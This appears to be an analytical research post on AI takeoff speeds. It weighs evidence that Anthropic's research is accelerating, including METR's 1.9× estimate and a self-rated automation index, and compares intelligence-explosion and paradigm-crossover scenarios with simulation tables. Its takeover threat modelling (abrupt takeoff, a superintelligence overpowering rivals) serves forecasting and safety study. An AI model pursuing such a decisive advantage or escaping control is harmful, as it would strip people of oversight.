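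A more direct test is whether progress in the incumbent paradigm also speeds up. In an intelligence explosion, researchers who work faster should improve old methods faster too, whereas a crossover alone should not speed up the old paradigm. However, most researchers leave the incumbent once it has lost, so its curve may flatten even if each remaining person gets more done. Both paradigms can also speed up for the same reason, such as better training data, which may be why non-reasoning models also improved faster in 2024. The test could have wrongly indicated an intelligence explosion then, and it can't be repeated for 2026 using Epoch AI's record, which no longer tracks non-reasoning models separately.

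A speed-up that continued after another paradigm arrived would be better evidence of an intelligence explosion, because one successor's S-curve couldn't explain it. But past paradigms arrived years apart, so this evidence would come too late for anyone worried about an explosion that takes a year and a half.

### How much of the research does AI do?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic has since published some in its R&D Automation Index, which rates each kind of research task from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" corresponds to AL4, where Claude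 does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. At AL3, people direct Claude closely. Over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

These figures are self-reported, and the rater was Claude itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may also overstate the underlying change. A category counts only when it moves from AL3 to AL4, so if many were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all up.

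The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the tasks on which people and Claude collaborate also took no time, only a tenth of the work would remain and research would go ten times as fast. The index is compatible with any speed-up in that range, and with a smaller one if supervision takes long enough.

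Supervision does seem to take a lot of time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports more of Anthropic's own figures. In March 2026, the company's AI agents worked more hours in total than people there did for the first time. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as those employees. But agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so if the reported hours include the waiting, six hours of agent work contain little more than one hour of activity. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose, from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

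### METR's inspection of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace itself comes from METR, an outside group, although it used Anthropic's data. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

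The baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so this speed-up comes on top of the one that accompanied reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current speed-up, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two more of METR's caveats: the index consists of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

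The lower figure of 1.4 is important because the public record differs. On Epoch AI's own index, the frontier across all companies kept rising at about 15 points a year until June 2026. Part of Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be catching up, since a company that starts behind the frontier must improve faster than the frontier to reach it. Another part may be out of public view because Anthropic's most recent models are unreleased. METR lists three that finished training between July and October.

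Those models also help to show whether Mythos Preview's jump above Anthropic's earlier trend was a single step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* connects the jump with leaked information about a new tier of larger models, and suggests that progress might then return to a slower pace. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at public models can still make a case for one step, but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding recent models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, here means AI that develops its own successors.)

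However, a faster slope does not by itself show that progress is accelerating. An explosion on the schedule worked out earlier would average 1.6 times its initial pace over the first year, which is within METR's interval. Its pace would be about 1.2 times the initial one in the first six months and 2.0 times in the second. A crossover with the same average would run at 1.6 times throughout. One company's models provide only a handful of scores in each half of the year, too few to measure this difference well.

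Outsiders also can't check how METR arrived at 80 per cent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. The speed-up could come from a way of using AI in research or from a new training method, which would be closer to a crossover. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

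### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Two of the tests above are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be automated research rather than more computation or other inputs.

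In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, describes a less certain private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the factor-of-2 threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks it already has.

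The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't distinguish 1.9 from the threshold of 2. Reaching that threshold also wouldn't establish an explosion, because a speed-up that rose to 2 and stayed there would meet it. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. Compounding would distinguish feedback with r above 1 from a crossover or a passing boost.

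### Is the loop strong enough?

Employees who use Anthropic's best internal model estimate in informal polls that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. There is no agreed way to convert such a figure into a speedup in overall progress. When staff reported a 4-fold gain from Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It offers a rough guess that making researchers about 5 times as fast would be enough, and suggests that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8 times.

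If overall progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these views give very different results.

| Productivity gain needed to double progress | Pace with a 4-fold gain | Pace with a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project) | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 1.8× | 2.9× |

METR's 1.9 lies within the last column. This mildly supports the view that AI caused much of the speed-up, but the range is so wide that almost any result would fit, and the employees may well be overestimating their gains.

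Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each ECI point raises research effort by 9 per cent, less than the 15 per cent that a self-sustaining loop needs. The new polls allow a rough update. A doubling of productivity between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model would reach the 15 per cent threshold only if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic gains 4.5 points in about eight weeks, and the polls were a few months apart, so the loop was probably still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research effort, because labour is only one input. Even so, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* judges that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

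Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is much more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. Returns to research diminish, so each gain in capability yields less acceleration and needs exponentially more computation and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up.

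He wrote in September, and METR's report has since weakened the last of these reasons, at least for Anthropic, but the others still stand. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Noahpinion also cites work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Such diminishing returns are compatible with everything METR found, since they would let AI double the pace of research but prevent that speedup from compounding. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

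### When both causes act together

A crossover and AI assistance can easily overlap. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra pace in METR's estimate, other causes alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks these other causes were more important in late 2025, when the speed-up began, and AI's contribution has grown since.

The main cause of faster progress could shift from a new training method to AI assistance with little change in the pace. In the Jones law, the two effects multiply. Suppose that the training method first raises the pace by a factor of 1.8 and AI assistance by 1.1, which makes progress almost twice as fast. A year later, the method is maturing and contributes only 1.2, while AI assistance contributes 1.6, for a product of 1.9. The frontier would have climbed along a nearly straight line throughout, the usual sign of a crossover, even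 though the speedup from AI assistance grew from 10 to 60 per cent. Observers who relied on the frontier would notice the feedback only once the training method's contribution had stopped falling.

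## Could a crossover itself cause an abrupt takeoff?

An intelligence explosion takes time to build up because each round of AI research has to finish before it can speed up the next, but a crossover needs no build-up. If the successor's curve were steep enough, and much of it lay above the point of overtaking, AI could become far more powerful within months even if people did all the research. Writers on AI have long disagreed about whether such a jump will happen on the way to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking.

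### What three writers expect from the next paradigm

Steven Byrnes makes the most developed case for an abrupt crossover in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from a paradigm whose algorithm is closer to the brain's, and doesn't think language models will ever reach it. He cites the human cortex as proof that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the plan for the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome. The same design, without modification, let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so at least one very powerful way of learning remains undiscovered.

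Byrnes expects that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He says *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research, allows millions of person-years for the same progress. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

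Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on feedback. He uses Nick Bostrom's (2014) formula, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In most accounts of an intelligence explosion, the difficulty keeps rising, but AIs doing the research increase the effort even faster. In Byrnes's account, the difficulty drops when someone finds the right paradigm, so the same effort produces much faster improvement. In the Jones law, this would be a very large rise in θ.

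Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff speeds* takes the opposite view. He expects weaker versions of any very powerful AI to come first and to have large effects of their own. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he makes this testable by predicting that the economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent decades, so even this slower takeoff would be obvious. He still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

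According to Byrnes's summary, gradualists argue that developers can make up for an AI system's weaknesses by running it faster than human thought, copying it, and giving it more computation. Developers can do this before AI matches people in other respects, so they will have used up most of these easy gains by the time it reaches human level overall.

Scott Alexander takes a third position in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), which answers people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He applies Lindy's law again. Transformers arrived nine years ago, so the typical wait for something equally important is nine more years, with a 25 per cent chance that it takes three or less. For an advance as big as deep learning, the typical wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance that it takes about five or less. If language models stop improving,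 he expects laboratories to spend a few months trying ideas they already have, after which progress would resume where it stopped, "going at the same rate". On this view, the crossover would hardly show in the long-run trend.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) approaches the question through the history of other technologies. It examines 38 trends and counts every jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress. It calls a jump "large" if it is worth at least a hundred years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

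| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust discontinuities, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first transatlantic telegraph. On average, 1.4 per cent of new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind. AI Impacts chose the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these rates as loose upper bounds. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the rate 8 per cent of technologies, compared with 32 per cent of AI Impacts' trends.

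These figures make an enormous jump unlikely by default, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because the same gain counts for more years of progress in a slow-moving field. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, which counts as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In AI, Forethought estimates that effective computation, which combines more chips with better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. A sudden 100,000-fold gain would therefore count as five years, too small for AI Impacts' list, although it could transform what AI can do.

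How abrupt an advance looks also depends on the trend line used. Ship sizes had been growing hyperbolically, and by that trend the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was only 11 or 13 years early, compared with about 400 years by a linear or exponential trend. If AI progress is already accelerating, a straight line fitted to past progress will make the next advance look more abrupt than it is.

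None of the three AI crossovers examined earlier produced a jump of more than about six years of progress at the old pace, which is mild evidence for the gradual view. But even if 30 per cent of crossovers produced a ten-year jump, a sample of three would include no such jump about a third of the time.

### How steep would the successor's curve be?

A crossover can also be abrupt without a large jump if the frontier's slope rises enough. AI Impacts found several records whose pace changed sharply around the arrival of a new technology.

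| Record | Pace before | Pace after | Speed-up | Jumps around the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8× | 19 years |
| Land speed, with jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91× | 12 and 13 years |
| Superconducting temperature, from 1986 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14× | 26, 140 and 10 years |

These cases don't support Alexander's expectation of an unchanged rate. Neither does AlexNet, after which the error rate in image recognition halved almost six times as often as before. In theory, the successor must be improving at least as fast as the incumbent at the crossover, but there is no limit on how much faster. Alexander's best argument is that laboratories adopt whatever lets them keep turning more computation into better results, so growth in computation sets the pace under every paradigm. But the pace stays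 the same only if each increase in computation brings the same gain as before, and the transformer gained more from additional computation than the LSTM did.

The largest speed-up, in the land-speed record after jets arrived, is less impressive than it looks because the record had almost stopped rising before then. If language models stall, a successor could likewise produce a large speed-up in AI just by restoring the old pace.

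Byrnes thinks the slope will be steep because the successor won't learn mainly by imitating people. Imitation gives language models powerful abilities early on but leaves it unclear how to improve them beyond what people already know. He compares the successor to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more. He challenges gradualists to say what would keep a brain-like system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further research once it can do impressive things.

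A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that early versions of the successor might be something like a thousand times less efficient, and that closing that gap would take a while. At a threefold improvement a year, roughly the recent pace of algorithmic progress, it would take a little over six years. Byrnes would reply that this pace comes from the incumbent paradigm, not the successor. He expects researchers to find the easy efficiency gains while the successor still looks irrelevant, and then to draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers whenever they get stuck.

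There is little evidence to decide between the two views, and the same evidence often fits both. For example, another commenter points out that several newer designs, such as Mamba, match the transformer without clearly beating it. One explanation is that most gains come from scale, so no new architecture will bring a sudden leap. Another, raised in a reply, is that the designs may share a limit of the whole approach, which is what Byrnes believes.

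### Data centres built for the incumbent

When researchers invented the transformer, nobody had the hardware to show what it could do. Five years passed before ChatGPT, and Alexander says most of this time went into scaling up. Large data centres will already exist when the next paradigm arrives, so any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could scale it up quickly.

Suppose we measure performance in years of ordinary progress ahead of or behind the frontier, which is the incumbent's best system, and a tenfold increase in computation improves the incumbent by one year. A small team builds a successor with a thousandth of the incumbent's computation, and it performs two years behind the frontier. Others then scale it up.

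| Successor's computation, relative to the incumbent's | If it gains as much from scale | If it gains twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | −2 | −2 |
| 1/100 | −1 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 0 | +2 |
| Equal | +1 | +4 |

If the developers had to wait for new chips, each tenfold increase would take about 1.6 years at the recent growth rate for notable models. With the chips already in place, they could go straight to full scale, and the frontier would jump by one or four years. If they took three steps of four months each, the steeper successor would draw level after the first. It would then gain two years' worth of progress every four months, six times the usual pace. The burst would end when the successor had caught up with the available hardware, and further scaling would again depend on new chips. (The example ignores the incumbent's own progress in the meantime.)

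Alexander's two claims are therefore in some tension. If existing hardware lets a successor scale up in months instead of years, it should improve faster than the old trend during those months.

AI Impacts doubts that spare hardware can cause a discontinuity, because if more hardware brought large gains cheaply, developers would already be using it. This is a good argument about the incumbent, but a successor that nobody has yet scaled up is an exception. AI Impacts allows for such exceptions when the opportunity to use more hardware appears suddenly, perhaps through the discovery of a single key algorithm. It similarly argues that running a new AI system on huge numbers of machines at once makes an existing jump larger but doesn't create one, since the change is small if each machine was already running a slightly worse system.

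In Byrnes's scenario, hardware is hardly a constraint. He expects training a human-level system to take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. If he means GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²² operations. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 now and will cost around $30,000 in five years. At the current price, the training run Byrnes expects would cost less than $15,000, and the estimated computation used for GPT-5 would be enough for about 3,000 such runs.

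If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew how, and rules that apply only to large data centres would miss most of them. But if useful experiments need so few resources, many people can try them, and one might expect partial successes to appear first. He answers that the missing ingredient is an idea, and that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, take a long time to find.

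### Would anyone see it coming?

Christiano's view depends on weaker versions being useful enough to attract money and attention. AI Impacts illustrates the economic reasoning with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets go faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the first such gun would be very expensive. Bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since their power per kilogram jumped while their cost-effectiveness did not clearly improve.

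This is less reassuring if the concern is danger, because the jump in explosive power mattered a great deal in 1945, whatever it cost. The argument also requires investors to know about the payoff in advance. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that people seem not to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already well worth developing them on a huge scale.

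Other jumps were easier to foresee. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight across it, travelling about four times as fast. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they didn't count towards this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were much faster than ships. Intercontinental missiles were similar, because a missile needs a very high speed to reach another continent at all. Grace says someone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

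A brain-like AI might be in the same position as those early aircraft. Until it could use language, it would score zero on most of today's benchmarks, however quickly its learning improved. To anticipate it, observers would need a measure of its progress comparable to the range and speed of early aircraft, and nobody has agreed on one.

Byrnes gives several reasons to expect little warning. The successor will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things language models can't. Training will be cheap, so its developers won't need early revenue to pay for chips. Engineers will have so many obvious improvements to make that preparing the current version for customers would waste their time. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive before the developers have finished testing, in a world much like today's.

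AlexNet partly supports his view, since earlier entries in the ImageNet contest showed no sign of it. But its jump equaled only a few years of progress.

Alexander's account also implies less warning than his conclusion of a gradual transition suggests. He thinks laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling language models still produces results. If so, no one will have tested the alternatives at scale when language models stall, and one of them could turn out to be well ahead. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replies that companies are probably already working on every available approach because they are in a race, although the full effort won't begin until scaling stalls. More early work would make the crossover smoother.

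Christiano's test could also give false reassurance. If language models made the economy double in four years, he would have been right that AI transforms the economy gradually, but a new paradigm could still overtake language models abruptly afterwards.

### How much of the path lies above the crossover?

A fast-improving successor is less of a threat if it soon reaches its ceiling, or if the incumbent was already powerful and society had adapted to it. The threat depends on how far AI still is from dangerous capability at the crossover. If that distance would take four years to cover at the old pace, doubling the pace, as reasoning models roughly did, would cut the time to two years. An eightfold increase, as happened with aircraft, would cut it to six months.

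In Byrnes's scenario, a brain-like system improves quickly and by a large amount. He argues that anything that could stop such a system short of superintelligence would also stop it from using language or doing original intellectual work, so by the time it looks impressive, it has already solved the hard problems. He also thinks it could go well beyond human level, since a digital brain could be larger and faster, and its copies could share what they learn.

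Human evolution is the main evidence that the step from unimpressive to dominant can be short. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering. A process that did might have produced many intermediate stages, including animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse than people at human skills. AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. AI developers do aim at the abilities they care about, so this is a fairly strong reply to the argument from evolution, though it doesn't answer the argument from AlphaZero.

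The successor could also build on language models, even if they aren't sufficient by themselves, as a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* notes. Reasoning models did this, and their initial gain was equivalent to less than two years of earlier progress. A hybrid would probably be useful early, which would bring in money and attention before the new method matured. Its development would look more like Christiano's forecast than Byrnes's.

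Byrnes doesn't think a few intermediate stages would help much. Even if mediocre human-level AI spread through the economy for some years before superintelligence arrived, the superintelligence could still outbid or overpower it. He argues that even with five stages instead of two, at least one step would be large enough to give whoever took it an overwhelming advantage. This argument depends on the steps being few, because with dozens of small ones, each new system would face rivals almost as capable as itself.

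### Why the simulations stop short of thirtyfold

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify the alternative, an explosion within the current paradigm. Their August 2025 simulations for Forethought start when AI has fully automated AI research. Thirty equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast have replaced each human researcher, while the stock of chips stays fixed. The simulations draw values for the main unknowns at random from wide ranges.

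| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r, corrected for compute bottlenecks | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits (years at the recent pace) | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In 57 per cent of the runs, at least one year contains three or more years of AI progress, and in 18 per cent, at least one year contains ten or more. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and possibly more than ten times. They say it won't be thirty times as fast "absent a major paradigm shift".

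The thirtyfold limit follows from the last row of the table, which caps software gains at 16 years' worth of progress in any run. No run can therefore fit 30 years of progress into one year, however fast it goes. The authors acknowledge that reaching that pace without a new paradigm would take efficiency gains of 30 orders of magnitude. The limit is only as reliable as their estimate of how far software can improve, which they describe as partly guesswork.

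The model also can't represent a paradigm shift. It describes software by a single number that rises towards a fixed ceiling and assumes that each doubling of effective computation keeps adding as much capability as it has in recent years. A successor would have its own ceiling and might gain more from each doubling. Davidson and Houlden say they left out both a radical new paradigm and an early stall in the current one, so their results understate the chance of extreme outcomes in either direction. They don't estimate how likely a shift is, and the simulations neither support nor contradict Byrnes.

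### A crossover while AI does the research

Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the next paradigm only in the way other software tools do. But a crossover could well happen when AI already does much of the research, and the one-off gain would then speed up further progress.

Suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let x be the number of times software efficiency has doubled since the crossover, and v the pace just before it. In Forethought's model, leaving out the ceiling,

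dx/dt = m·v·2^(γx), where γ = p·(1 − 1/r).

Here p is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles, and its median is 0.3. Without a crossover, m is 1. If the successor quadruples research productivity, θ, then m becomes 4. The successor could instead bring a one-time jump in efficiency, which raises x and leaves m at 1.

The next table gives the lead over a world without the crossover, in doublings of efficiency. It assumes one doubling a month beforehand.

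| Effect of the crossover | r | Lead at once | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency jumps 16-fold | 0.6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Efficiency jumps 16-fold | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficiency jumps 16-fold | 1.2 | 4 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| θ rises fourfold | 0.6 | 0 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| θ rises fourfold | 1 | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| θ rises fourfold | 1.2 | 0 | 45 | infinite |

The gain from a one-off jump in efficiency fades when r is below 1, because the extra AI researchers can't make up for ideas getting harder to find. When r is above 1, the gain grows.

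A rise in θ has a larger effect because it speeds up all later research. It makes the whole process run four times as fast, so after three months AI is where it would otherwise have been after twelve, whatever the value of r. But if r is 0.6, progress soon uses up the easier ideas. At the crossover, progress is four times as fast as it would have been without the rise, but a year later it is only 1.4 times as fast. The lead over where AI would otherwise have been approaches a limit of ten doublings.

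With r at 1.2, the crossover and the feedback strongly amplify each other. Feedback alone raises the pace from 1 doubling a month to 1.7 over a year, which is hardly abrupt. The crossover alone, with r at 1, raises it to 4 and leaves it there. Together they raise it to 24 within six months, and the equation's solution becomes infinite after about seven. Efficiency would have doubled 51 times by month six, so a ceiling or the time needed for training would almost certainly limit growth before then. Even so, a moderate crossover and weak feedback could together produce a takeoff that neither would cause alone.

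A crossover could also restart an explosion that had begun to fade. In the full model, r falls in a straight line to zero as software approaches its ceiling. Starting from the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the distance, or less than two years' worth of progress. Suppose a successor arrives halfway to the ceiling, when r is down to 0.6. If it only raises the ceiling, a restart is very unlikely, because the total distance would have to more than triple, from 11 to over 33 years' worth of progress, before r rose above 1 again. If the successor instead starts on a fresh curve with its own easy improvements, r could return to 1.2 immediately, which would restart the explosion. The burst of progress after AlexNet favours the fresh curve, but people were doing the research then, and many more of them joined the field once the new method had won.
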